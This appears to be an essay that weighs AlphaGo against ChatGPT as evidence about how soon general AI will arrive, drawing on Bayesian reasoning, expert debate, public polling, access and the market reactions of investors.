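AlphaGo Zero started from random play. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (Lyre, 2019) reports that after three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero reached the strength of the version that beat Lee Sedol, and that it beat AlphaGo 100 games to 0. According to Silver, it also rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had developed over centuries. It later dropped some of them in favor of its own, which professionals now study.

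DeepMind's method had become much more general, but each trained program could still play only one game. The copy of AlphaZero that mastered chess could not play shogi, and MuZero needed separate training for each of the dozens of Atari video games it could learn. The philosopher Lyre called these programs remarkable steps towards AGI but thought AlphaZero "still a long way from real AGI", because someone had to specify a goal before it could learn anything.

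Outside games, the results were useful but fairly modest. Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell University, lists gains of about 4% in video compression at YouTube and in on-chip memory use. Versions that DeepMind specialised for problems such as designing chips or sorting data improved on earlier results by 5–30%.

In *From games to biology and beyond*, an essay for the tenth anniversary of the Seoul match, Hassabis (2026) presents AlphaGo as the start of work that led to AlphaFold, the protein-structure program that won him a share of a Nobel Prize, and to AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms. Dean doubts that either program took its main ideas from AlphaGo, despite their names. Dean is probably right about AlphaFold, which predicts a structure from data and doesn't learn by playing against itself. The case of AlphaEvolve is less clear. It searches through many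 candidates and scores them, as AlphaGo did, but so did many programs before AlphaGo. Hassabis also has an interest in tracing DeepMind's successes back to its most famous one. He and Dean agree that AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems, builds on AlphaGo.

### Why critics thought Go proved little

DeepMind described AlphaGo's successors as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, called such claims overstated because the programmers had built so much in. His main examples, according to *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019), were that the programs didn't discover tree search or the rules for themselves, and that they couldn't cope with a variation of the game without more training. A strong human player, by contrast, could still play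 on a slightly larger board, though worse than usual.

MuZero later learned to play without being given the rules, though DeepMind still supplied the tree search. Marcus thought AI needed more built-in knowledge, and that DeepMind was drawing the wrong lesson from programs that already had a good deal of it.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued more broadly in 2017 that we can usually infer a person's wider competence from an impressive performance, but that we mistakenly do the same with machines. Someone who can tell us that a photograph shows people playing frisbee in a park also knows roughly what shape a frisbee is and that nobody eats one. A person who could beat Lee Sedol could also follow a conversation and learn a new board game in an afternoon, but AlphaGo's victory was not evidence that it could do either.

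A later case supports his point. In April 2019, OpenAI's program for the team video game Dota 2 beat the world champions. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. The program won 99.4% of its competitive games, but Canaan and colleagues note that one team beat it ten times in a row. People who had watched only the championship match could easily have missed that weakness. Canaan and colleagues also argue that no game can fairly test whether a machine has human-level intelligence, because machines differ too much from people in how they see, act and learn.

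People who took AlphaGo more seriously could reply that it had learned its judgement from examples and practice, and that learning can be tried on other problems. By contrast, IBM's engineers had programmed chess knowledge from grandmasters into Deep Blue, which examined more than 100 million positions a second and was useless for anything else. AlphaZero's success at chess and shogi, announced in December 2017, was the best support for this reply, although it was still limited to board games.

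Both sides could also appeal to how simple AlphaGo was. Dean agrees with a DeepMind engineer who called it "really a very, very simple program", made of fairly standard parts that students now learn about in class. The Go results could not settle whether such a program beat the best players because Go takes less intelligence than people had thought, as happened with chess, or because intelligence is simpler than people had thought. The second possibility is roughly what alarmed Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2016.

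### How far should each event move a forecast?

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI within 20 years, which is odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if AGI is coming within 20 years than if it isn't. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives the new odds:

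new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

With a ratio of 1.5, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.375, a probability of 27%. With a ratio of 4, they rise to 1, a probability of 50%. All the numbers in the table are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

| Evidence | Its chance if AGI is within 20 years | Its chance if AGI is further off | Likelihood ratio | New probability of AGI within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
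| AlphaGo | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 27% |
| ChatGPT | 40% | 10% | 4 | 50% |
| ChatGPT, as a critic might see it | 40% | 25% | 1.6 | 29% |

The ratio doesn't depend on how surprising the event is. If AlphaGo had been twice as surprising, with chances of 15% and 10% instead of 30% and 20%, the ratio would still be 1.5. This is why researchers could be wrong about Go by most of a decade and reasonably leave their forecasts of human-level AI almost unchanged.

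AlphaGo's ratio is low because a superhuman Go program could easily exist in a world where AGI is a century away. Go has fixed rules and a clear score, and a computer had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, but no general system followed soon after. ChatGPT's ratio is higher because, if AGI were far off, one would expect separate programs for recipes, letters and medical terms. A single system that attempts all of them looks more like an early version of AGI.

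A critic would dispute the 10%. The internet contains examples of nearly everything people write, so a good enough imitator of text will seem to have broad abilities whether or not it understands anything. Such an imitator might be fairly likely even if AGI is far off. Raising the 10% to 25% cuts the ratio to 1.6, barely above AlphaGo's. Brooks's warning also applies more strongly to a chatbot than to a Go program, because we are most used to judging people's competence by how fluently they write.

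The right ratio also depends on what a person already knew. Someone who had used GPT-3 since 2020 had already seen one model attempt many tasks, and should have given ChatGPT a ratio not far above 1. Applying both ratios in turn raises a 20% probability to 27% and then to 60%, but that would be correct only if ChatGPT were just as informative to someone who had already learned from AlphaGo. Both events showed what large neural networks could do with enough data and computing power, so a careful forecaster would count that shared evidence only once.

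### The case against language models as a route to AGI

If ChatGPT's breadth was only imitation, later models should do badly on problems unlike any in their training, and Marcus thinks they do. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he welcomes a paper by Apple researchers who tested "reasoning models", which write out long working before they answer. The researchers used classic puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Marcus concludes that even these models can't reliably reason beyond the kinds of problem they trained on.

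The puzzle is a less clear test of reasoning than it looks. A tower of n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so ten discs take at least 1,023. Most people who understand the method would make a mistake writing out that many moves, and nobody would conclude that they couldn't reason. But a short program can list them without error, so the failures show that the models were less reliable than ordinary software at following a simple procedure.

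Results in mathematics are much harder to explain as imitation. In 2025, a version of Google's Gemini model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The problems are new each year, so a model can't pass by remembering the answers. By September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was asking Noam Brown, who had helped build champion poker programs before working on reasoning models at OpenAI, what "the current explosion of maths progress" implied for automated AI research (Patel 2026, *Noam Brown*). Marcus can still say that language models are unreliable, but the stronger claim that they only recombine what they have read no longer fits the evidence well.

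Thore Graepel, who helped create AlphaGo, raises a different objection based on move 37. 机器之心's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026) reports on his essay arguing that language models do not reason at all. AlphaGo's policy network supplied intuition, and its search checked that intuition against possible futures. In Graepel's view, a language model supplies only the intuition, and writing out its working just extends the next-word prediction. He adds that it keeps no explicit record of beliefs or their strength, that it does not separate knowledge from reasoning, and that it often makes up its explanations after the fact. LeCun praised the essay and said that real reasoning must involve search.

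David Duvenaud, a professor at the University of Toronto, replied that all three complaints also apply to people. Graepel answered that people do reason badly on their own, but reason better with pen and paper, and better still when they follow the scientific method. Duvenaud then asked whether language models with similar tools would count as reasoning too, and whether Graepel planned to build them.

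That seems close to the truth. *Metis Reasoning* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company Graepel launched in October 2026, which says there are problems that "no amount of scaling can solve". The company wants AI to keep an explicit record of its knowledge and accept a new claim only when the evidence supports it. In the system the essay describes, language models would propose steps and use tools. Graepel has a product to promote, but his disagreement with Duvenaud is narrower than it first appears, because both expect language models to be part of a system that reasons and differ about how much must be added.

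Graepel asked another critic three better questions: are these models reliable where nobody can check the answer, have they produced powerful new scientific theories, and would the critic let one decide on a course of medical treatment? The critic conceded "not yet", but blamed current training methods rather than language models themselves. One case from DeepMind bears on the question about science. Hassabis writes that its "co-scientist" system arrived at the same hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance that researchers at Imperial College London had spent years developing. This is impressive, but people knew the system's hypothesis was good because the researchers had already developed it themselves.

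The most lasting objection is that a language model changes little after its developers finish training it, whereas a new employee gets better at the job every week. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, and he wants machines that keep learning from their own experience. He has founded a company to fix this problem, so he isn't neutral, but researchers far more optimistic about language models describe the same difficulty. 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* summarises a September 2026 discussion in which Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, said that models start to lose older abilities after hundreds of small updates. Reinforcement learning does less damage but adds little new knowledge.

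Despite this, the participants did not expect a long wait. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who took part in the same discussion, thought that within three or four years AI might surpass the best human experts at all cognitive work done on a computer. Even Sutton calls the loss of old abilities "totally curable".

### How AlphaGo's methods returned

Since 2024, developers have improved language models partly by adding methods from AlphaGo. The clearest case is AlphaProof, which combines a language model with AlphaZero's search and reinforcement learning. Hassabis calls it the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. AlphaProof writes proofs in a formal language, so a computer can check every step. This makes proving theorems much like playing Go, because the rules are fixed, each step is a move, and the program wins if the checker accepts the proof. Together with a geometry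 program, AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, a year before Gemini reached gold. Hassabis says Gemini's approach was also "inspired by AlphaGo", but doesn't explain how.

Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as sums with a known result or code that must pass a test. Lambert calls this "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The order of training is similar to AlphaGo's. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to imitate strong human players and then rewarded it for winning. Developers now train a model to imitate human text and then reward it for correct answers. In both cases, the reward depends only on whether the program succeeded.

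Using more computing power to produce each answer also improves language models' results, as it did AlphaGo's. OpenAI reported that its reasoning model of September 2024, o1, scored higher on a hard American school mathematics contest as it increased the computing power spent on training, and also as it increased the amount spent on answering. Silver and colleagues found that a version of AlphaGo running on many machines beat the single-machine version in 77% of games.

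Reinforcement learning has clearly returned, but whether reasoning models really search depends on how search is defined. AlphaProof searches as AlphaGo did, by comparing many branches. A model that writes out its working may try an approach, detect a mistake and go back, but it does so within one long text, without a separate search tree or evaluator. Graepel is right that this mechanism differs, but a long text can serve much of the same purpose if the aim is to consider several options before choosing.

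These methods depend on the language model, too. A program that strung together random words would almost never prove a theorem, so it would have almost no rewards to learn from. AlphaGo Zero could start from random play because every game of Go has a winner. In the discussion that 张 summarises, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, estimated that learning to imitate artificial examples of reasoning takes a model 80% of the way to its final form before reinforcement learning begins.

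A sceptic can cite this history to argue that predicting text was never enough, since the biggest gains in mathematics came after developers added rewards and more computing time per answer. An enthusiast can argue that language models were the missing part, because they let developers apply AlphaGo's method beyond games. Both may be right, in which case they mostly disagree about whether a reasoning model still counts as a language model.

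AlphaGo was therefore somewhat better evidence about AGI than it seemed in 2016. Someone who had known that its training methods would later improve general systems might have given it a likelihood ratio of 2 instead of 1.5, which would raise the illustrative 20% to 33%, compared with 50% for ChatGPT. But nobody watching in Seoul could have known this. DeepMind's plan was to solve intelligence through games. O'Neill credits Alec Radford of OpenAI with the idea of predicting huge amounts of text instead, and describes this change as a leap of human intuition rather than an improvement on the earlier approach. If nobody had made that leap, people might now see AlphaGo as they see Deep Blue, as a great program for one game.

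## Did it matter that people could use ChatGPT but only watch AlphaGo?

Access mattered a good deal to the public, but only because ChatGPT could do so many things. Within a few years of the Seoul match, anyone could download a superhuman Go program for free, but few people who didn't play Go noticed. From 2020, GPT-3 could attempt many of the same tasks as ChatGPT, but it was harder to try, and most people never heard of it.

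### Counting viewers and users

The usual figure for AlphaGo's audience is 280 million Chinese viewers for the five games against Lee Sedol. Kai-Fu Lee and the Wired article *Divided We Fail* (on Magzter) both give this figure without a source. Google's own figures were smaller, even though it had an incentive to publicise a large number. Just after the match, Google reported that "tens of millions" had watched live streams in China and that the match's hashtag had drawn 200 million page views on the social network Weibo. It later put the Chinese online audience at 60 million.

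Television could account for some of the gap. The 280 million figure may also be the sum of the audiences for all five games, at about 56 million each, in which case a fan who watched every game would be counted five times. That is a guess, but 60 million is the safer figure.

Lee writes that most Americans barely noticed the match. The English commentary on YouTube peaked at 99,896 simultaneous viewers during the first game, according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016). That figure covers the whole English-speaking world, and the peak came at 2:30 a.m. in New York. But Americans could easily have heard about the match. It made the front page of the New York Times, and US searches for the rules of Go jumped. Terah Lyons, a technology adviser to President Obama, told Wired that her team had cheered AlphaGo on, but "the next day the rest of the White House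 forgot about it."

The two famous user figures for ChatGPT, one million and 100 million, come from different kinds of source. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the first million users on 5 December 2022, five days after the launch. People had to register, so the company could count them directly, though nobody outside it could check the count. Analysts at the bank UBS used web-traffic data from the company Similarweb to estimate that 100 million people visited in January 2023. OpenAI announced 100 million weekly users in November 2023, which makes the UBS estimate believable but doesn't confirm it.

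If 60 million people watched AlphaGo in China alone, its audience was not much smaller than ChatGPT's after two months, though counts of viewers and users are only roughly comparable. The number of people reached therefore can't be the main reason ChatGPT changed expectations more.

### Taking someone else's word for it

Most people who watched AlphaGo could not tell a good move from a bad one, so they relied on commentators and journalists to explain the games. ChatGPT's users could ask about something they already understood and judge the answer for themselves.

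Researchers who counted how Chinese and American news articles framed AlphaGo, and also read them closely, found that the Chinese press was more likely to present it as non-threatening. They attributed this to cultural differences and to the two countries' different understandings of Go. State control of the Chinese press could also be part of the reason. When Ke Jie lost the first game of his match against AlphaGo in May 2017, Chinese newspapers ran brief reports that left out Google's name. Press coverage is therefore weak evidence of what Chinese readers thought, but the finding fits Kai-Fu Lee's memory of a country more excited than frightened.

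Some of the boldest claims appeared before the Seoul match. When *Nature* published DeepMind's paper in January 2016, it also ran an editorial that called AlphaGo an "intuitive computer". The editorial warned that people could hardly check the workings of such machines, which would "demand faith". *The technological drama of AI* (Minocher, 2024) contrasts this with the reaction of Go players, traced through newsletters and 837 posts on an online Go forum. Players doubted that beating Fan Hui proved much, and they were interested in practical uses. One asked what AlphaGo could do for the game, and others hoped it would set them practice problems or review their games with them.

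People could only watch AlphaGo because DeepMind never released it. After the last game in Seoul, Hassabis said there were no concrete plans for a public version. Few people could have run it at full strength themselves, since the version that beat Fan Hui could use 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. But ChatGPT also needs a data centre, and OpenAI let people use it through a web page, as Google could have done with AlphaGo.

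Google was more cautious than Nature, writing in its account of the match that AI was still a long way from a machine that could flexibly do the full range of human intellectual work. Spectators who believed this would have had no reason to expect AGI soon. OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT was also modest, but its readers could try the chatbot and judge for themselves.

### British opinion during the match

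A British survey on fear of AI came out during the match, which makes it look like a reaction to AlphaGo. Conn's *AlphaGo and AI Fears* (2016), written for the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, discusses the two together as the week's big AI news. The survey, which YouGov had carried out for the British Science Association, found that 36% of people thought AI threatened humanity's long-term survival. Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) adds that 60% expected robots and AI to lead to fewer jobs within ten years.

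But Business Insider's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* (2016) appeared on 11 March, when Lee Sedol had lost two games and still had three to play. None of the 2,000 or so respondents could have known the result of the match, and most had probably answered before the first game. The survey is more useful as a record of how worried the British already were.

Two other polls did mention AlphaGo. On 28 January, the day after DeepMind announced its win over Fan Hui, YouGov (2016) asked 4,389 British adults whether computers would become as intelligent as humans in the next hundred years. No more than 28% chose any one answer. On 18 March, three days after the last game in Seoul, YouGov (2016) asked 5,018 adults whether they were more excited or afraid about the future of AI. The percentages for the two answers were within six points of each other.

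The two polls used different questions, so they can't show whether the Seoul match changed anyone's mind. Both questions began by describing AlphaGo's win to people, including those who had never heard of it, but even then the public was split.

### GPT-3: general, but hard to try

GPT-3 had a wide range of abilities in 2020 but did not shock the public, which suggests that range alone was not enough. From a written prompt, it could translate, answer questions, summarise a document or write a short program. This impressed people who followed AI closely. Some had thought it would be a long time before a machine could write working code or pick up a pattern from a single example, as GPT-3 often could. The forecast date on Metaculus for the weaker form of AGI was also much earlier that summer than it would be a year later.

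The wider public showed little sign of alarm before ChatGPT. YouGov regularly asks Britons to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. According to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023), 5% chose robots or AI in 2016 and 7% in February 2022, after AlphaGo and GPT-3. By early summer 2023, the share had risen to 17%.

Not all of that rise can be attributed to ChatGPT. The 2023 poll followed the AI researchers' widely reported statement on extinction, which may have influenced respondents. Opinion was also shifting before ChatGPT. The share who wanted the government to make contingency plans for threats from AI rose from 27% in 2016 to 44% in 2022, and then to 64% in 2023. But the 20-point increase after ChatGPT took about a year, while the 17-point increase before it took six.

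GPT-3 was much harder to use than ChatGPT, at least at first. OpenAI opened it up in stages.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| June 2020 | Developers could apply to use GPT-3 |
| November 2021 | OpenAI dropped the waiting list in the countries it served |
| January 2022 | OpenAI made models trained to follow instructions its standard ones |
| November 2022 | OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a free chat window |

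The third change made a big difference to beginners. The original GPT-3 continued whatever text it was given, even when the user wanted something else. In an example that OpenAI published in January 2022, someone asks it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and it responds with a list of similar requests, such as explaining gravity to a six-year-old. Experienced users knew how to phrase a prompt to avoid this, but most other people would have concluded that the program was broken. The newer models usually gave an explanation.

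The dates also weaken the simple argument that access made the difference. By early 2022, OpenAI's GPT-3 service had no waiting list, its models followed instructions, and new users got some free credit and a web page for typing prompts. A member of the public could have signed up that spring and had much of what ChatGPT offered in December, but few people did. They had to know the service existed, then get past a page of technical settings and pricing based on the amount of text. ChatGPT was free, had no settings to understand, and let people ask follow-up questions or complain about an answer, as they would with a person.

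The free chat window seems to have mattered more than improvements in the model, at least for the timing of the public excitement. GPT-3 is an imperfect comparison because ChatGPT ran on a better model, and the public might have ignored the GPT-3 of 2020 even in a free chat window. But developers could already pay to use early GPT-3.5 models from the spring of 2022, and no wave of public excitement followed. Improvements in the model between then and November were fairly small, while the number of users rose enormously.

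### Free Go programs

Go provides the opposite case, a superhuman system that anyone could use but that did only one thing. In October 2017, soon after DeepMind published its paper on AlphaGo Zero, the programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto began making an open copy. DeepMind had not released the trained network, so he had to start from random play. He calculated that his computer would need about 1,700 years to play as many practice games as DeepMind's had, and asked for volunteers to share the work. By February 2021 they had generated more than 21 million games for the program, Leela Zero, which amateurs and professionals now use.

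Open programs such as Leela Zero gave Go players much of what they had wanted from AlphaGo. Minocher cites a study of 1.3 million moves by professionals, which compared South Korean players who had access to Go programs with players who lacked access during military service. Only the players with access made better decisions. They improved after open programs let them see how the AI assessed a position, not after they saw which moves AlphaGo played in its games. This is direct evidence that people learn more from using a system than from watching it, but the study measured how well the players played Go, not what they thought about AI.

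No one called Leela Zero a Sputnik moment, partly because it repeated something AlphaGo had already done. But a free AlphaGo in March 2016 would probably not have made much difference outside the Go world either. A beginner loses to any competent Go program, and losing to AlphaGo feels much the same as losing to a far weaker one. Only a very good player can tell from a game how strong AlphaGo is, whereas most adults can tell whether a chatbot has written a decent letter.

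### Governments and researchers

Hands-on use can't explain the policy changes in Asia. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, and people there had to get around both the company's restrictions and the state's internet controls to try it. The Politburo still took up general AI within five months of ChatGPT's release. South Korea announced its trillion-won programme two days after a match in which only Lee Sedol played AlphaGo. Officials act on what their advisers and rivals are doing, and they don't need to use the system themselves to do that.

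Researchers could also learn from AlphaGo without playing it, because DeepMind had described its design in detail. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, told Conn that AlphaGo contained nothing radically new. Researchers had expected a strong Go program to need a new way to break the board into parts, as people do, but AlphaGo managed without one. Russell concluded that existing techniques "may be more powerful than we thought". Victoria Krakovna, a machine-learning researcher and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, went further and suggested that general AI might need fewer breakthroughs than people had thought. Both drew these lessons from AlphaGo's design, and most people could not have learned them by watching the games.

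Access therefore explains more about the public's reaction than about that of governments or specialists. It may still have affected both indirectly, since an official whose children use a chatbot for homework has another reason to read briefings on AI.

### Does using AI change what people think it can do?

It seems natural that using ChatGPT would raise people's estimates of AI, because they can try it on their own work. A program that drafts your report is harder to dismiss than one you watch win a game of Go. People also tend to assume that anything that writes fluently understands what it writes.

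But using a system also exposes its mistakes. A lawyer who asks ChatGPT about a point of law may get a confident wrong answer, and will know that it is wrong. In early 2023, researchers found a way to beat one of the best Go programs with moves that even a human amateur could have answered. The Go world had regarded such programs as far beyond any human player, and nobody would have found the weakness by watching AlphaGo's games against Lee Sedol. The weakness in OpenAI's Dota 2 program likewise became apparent only when the public could play against it.

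Polling gives some support to the view that being able to use ChatGPT mattered. Public First, a British research company, surveyed 2,000 people in the UK after ChatGPT came out. In the survey, 38% said AI had progressed faster than they expected and 8% said slower, and 46% of those under 35 had already used ChatGPT. But people who had never used it could easily have been surprised by what they read in the news.

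Other polls don't show belief in near-term human-level AI rising with chatbot use. In 2023, 49% of UK residents thought AI could reach human-level intelligence by the 2030s, and a year later 47% did, according to *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024), a summary from the American technology think tank ITIF. If trying a chatbot usually persuaded people that human-level AI was close, that share should have risen as more people tried one. But the people most open to persuasion may have already changed their minds by 2023, in which case the poll began too late to detect the effect.

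Fear for jobs has not obviously changed either. By 2025/26, 56% of UK adults had used AI that produces text or speech in the previous three months, according to DSIT, the British government's technology department. In 2026, King's College London found that 57% of the public expected AI to cause widespread unemployment. That is close to the 60% who expected fewer jobs in March 2016, when almost nobody had used such a system. But widespread unemployment is much worse than fewer jobs, so people may well have become more worried even though the percentages are similar.

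Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024) argue in *Are the robots taking over?* that people's views of AI depend on how close they are to it, how much they know, what the media tell them, and whether they are thinking of a particular application or AI in general. This proposal is plausible, but they did not test it with an experiment. To test the effect of use, researchers could give a chatbot to a random half of a group of people who had never tried one, and ask everyone the same questions before and after. Ordinary polls can't isolate this effect, because people who choose to use ChatGPT probably already thought more highly of AI.

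Using an AI system may well at first raise people's estimates of what it can do and later lower them. In the first hour, a chatbot answers questions that no computer has answered for them before, and over the following months they find out where it goes wrong. Millions of people first used ChatGPT within the same few weeks, and they could show one another the results. AlphaGo's audience had also watched together, but they could not try the system themselves after the match.

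## Did commercial stakes make the difference?

Commercial stakes probably explain why the shock of ChatGPT lasted so long, but they don't explain why that shock was about general AI. AlphaGo was not a commercial product, and it didn't threaten any large company's income. ChatGPT looked like a threat to Google's main business within a week, and technology companies have spent heavily on rival systems ever since. Spending on that scale makes people think something important is coming. But most of the investors were betting on chatbots as a business, which could be a good bet however far away AGI is.

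### What DeepMind earned after AlphaGo

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for £400 million, then about $600 million. According to Business Insider's *Google is using DeepMind's AI to slash its enormous electricity bill*, DeepMind had yet to make Google any money when it announced its first big saving in July 2016, four months after the match in Seoul. It had found a way to cool Google's data centres with less electricity.

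*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on records from thousands of sensors, such as temperatures and pump speeds, to predict how efficiently a data centre would run under different settings. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system wouldn't recommend anything unsafe. The system reduced the energy used for cooling by 40%.

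Cooling is only part of a data centre's overhead, the electricity it uses beyond what its computers need, and this overhead fell by 15%. If the overhead is 12 units for every 100 the computers use, a 15% cut saves 1.8 units, or less than 2% of the data centre's electricity. That saving is worth having for a company of Google's size, but it isn't a new business. The system Evans and Gao describe used neither self-play nor tree search, so it probably owed little to AlphaGo.

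DeepMind was far from covering its own costs, according to its accounts, as reported in Business Insider's *Google's cutting edge artificial intelligence unit is costing millions* (2018).

| | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | £40.3 million | £54.4 million |
| Staff costs | £104.7 million | £200 million |
| Total expenses | £164 million | £333.8 million |
| Loss before tax | £126.6 million | £281.9 million |

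DeepMind's revenue covered about a quarter of its expenses in 2016 and a sixth in 2017. Even these figures overstate its commercial success, because all of its 2016 revenue came from other parts of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research*. Alphabet earned $19 billion in 2016 and could easily afford the losses. DeepMind therefore had no outside customers or investors to satisfy.

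Other companies had little reason to hurry either. Even the six that backed South Korea's research institute after the match promised only small sums.

### Google's "code red"

On 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release, Carpenter asked in Fortune whether people might use the chatbot in place of a search engine (*OpenAI’s ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution. Should Google be worried?*, 2022). Later that month, Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times that Google's managers had declared a "code red". The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved staff from research and other departments to work on new AI products, targeting a conference in May. One executive called the effort make or break for Google's future.

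Google's researchers had developed the technology behind ChatGPT, and the company had a chatbot, LaMDA, that could rival OpenAI's. But advertising brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue. Its search page earns money when people click on ads, and someone who has just read a complete answer has little reason to click on anything. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee who ran a competing start-up, called this a "business model issue". A chatbot that made things up could also damage a reputation that Google had spent decades building. OpenAI had no search advertising revenue to lose and much less of a reputation to protect.

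Microsoft was in a different position. It sells Word and Excel, and a program that drafts letters and summarises documents might have competed with them. But Microsoft had been investing in OpenAI since 2019, when it put in $1 billion, so it could build the same abilities into its own products (O'Brien, 2023, *Microsoft announces major investment in artificial intelligence startup OpenAI*). On 23 January 2023 the two companies announced a further investment, described only as "multi-year, multi-billion dollar" (OpenAI, 2023). By early 2025 Microsoft had put in about $13 billion, according to a column by Parmy Olson in the Taipei Times. The 2023 agreement also kept Microsoft as OpenAI's only supplier of cloud computing, so OpenAI would spend some of the money on Microsoft's computing services.

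OpenAI began charging as well. It announced a subscription, ChatGPT Plus, on 1 February 2023, nine weeks after the launch, at $20 a month.

Google introduced Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, the following Monday. That Wednesday, Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9% and the company lost $100 billion in market value after Reuters pointed out a factual error in an advertisement for Bard. Coulter and Bensinger add in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* that a company event the same day had disappointed investors, who feared Google was losing ground to Microsoft.

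The wrong answer probably mattered because investors were unsure whether Google could catch up, and this was the first public evidence. The error itself can't have cost Google $100 billion in future sales. Investors had been fairly calm until then, and Alphabet's shares had risen 15% since the start of the year. They soon changed their minds again. After Google showed new AI tools at its conference in May, the shares gained 12%, or $160 billion, within days (Fortune, 2023).

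### Measuring the reaction of the whole stock market

Economists use an event study to separate the effect of news on share prices from their ordinary ups and downs. They first work out how a share usually moves with the market. Suppose it tends to rise 1.2% when the market rises 1%. If the market rises 1% on the day of an announcement and the share rises 3%, the remaining 1.8 percentage points are the "abnormal return", which they attribute to the announcement. They can add up the abnormal returns over several days if investors take time to react. The method assumes that nothing else affected those shares in particular on the same days.

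In *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023), Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang applied this to the release of ChatGPT. For each of the 19,265 tasks that make up American occupations in their list, they used one of OpenAI's models to assess whether ChatGPT, or software built on it, could at least halve the time a worker needed without lowering the quality. They combined the answers into a score for each occupation, then used millions of online career profiles to find which occupations each listed company employed. Companies with many lawyers and programmers scored high for exposure to AI, while construction companies scored low.

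They then sorted the companies into five groups by exposure and compared the top group with the bottom one. In a revised version, Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024) report that shares in the most exposed companies returned 0.44% a day more than shares in the least exposed in the two weeks after the release, or almost 5% in total. In the 2023 version, the gap was more than 9% by the end of March, though GPT-4 had come out by then.

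Enthusiasm for technology shares does not fully explain the reaction, because the gap remained when the economists left out technology companies and when they compared companies only within the same industry. Financial companies as a whole lost value, for example, but the more exposed ones did better than the less exposed ones.

The most likely explanation is that investors expected lower wage bills. The gains were larger where AI could do the main part of a job, as with proofreaders, than where it helped only with side tasks, as with financial managers. Employers later seem to have acted on this. Eisfeldt and colleagues found that, after ChatGPT's release, occupations one standard deviation more exposed to AI had about 8% fewer job advertisements.

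However, a single event is a weak basis for a precise number. On the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, the head of the US central bank signalled that interest rates would rise more slowly, and American shares jumped. Adjusting for the market removes some of this effect, and comparing companies within industries removes more. But if companies with many office workers are more sensitive to interest rates, part of the 5% may be due to the interest rate news.

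No comparable study of AlphaGo's effect on share prices seems to exist, for Alphabet or any other company. The method of Eisfeldt and colleagues would not work here, because almost no company employs people to play Go. A study of Alphabet alone would be possible but difficult. The match lasted a week, investors had known since January that AlphaGo was strong, and DeepMind's revenue was tiny compared with Alphabet's profit. The study would still be worth doing, because an investor who saw the win as a sign of AGI would have wanted to own Alphabet shares, whatever DeepMind was earning.

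### Did investors believe in AGI?

The rise in exposed companies' share prices is poor evidence that investors believed in AGI. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argues that if investors expected AI to transform the economy, companies that AI can replace should lose value, especially those whose main asset is a well-trained workforce, because any competitor could soon get the same skills from AI. Eisfeldt and colleagues found roughly the opposite. Companies with the most replaceable work gained value, as one would expect if investors thought AI would cut those companies' costs without taking their customers.

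High share prices for AI companies are also ambiguous evidence of what investors expect. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) presents a model in which people buy AI shares as a kind of insurance, because the shares should rise if AI takes their income. On this view, the price may be high even though most buyers think such an upheaval is unlikely. The model describes how investors might think, but there is no direct evidence that they do think this way. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, had AI agents write everything in the paper except the preface.

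Interest rates should be a better test, because they reflect what people expect of the whole economy. People who expect to be very rich or dead in twenty years have less reason to save now. If investors start to expect AGI, long-term rates should therefore rise, since borrowers would have to offer more interest to attract money.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bonds around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields, the interest that investors earn on these bonds, tended to fall around the releases and stay lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that forecasters took as good news about AI progress.

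It is unclear what the fall in yields means. The 2025 version of the study suggested that investors might have come to expect slower growth, or thought either paradise or catastrophe less likely. The 2026 version suggests that they may take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. Both are possible, because yields could fall if investors expect less from AI, but also if they are less sure what to expect, since uncertainty makes people save more and so lowers rates.

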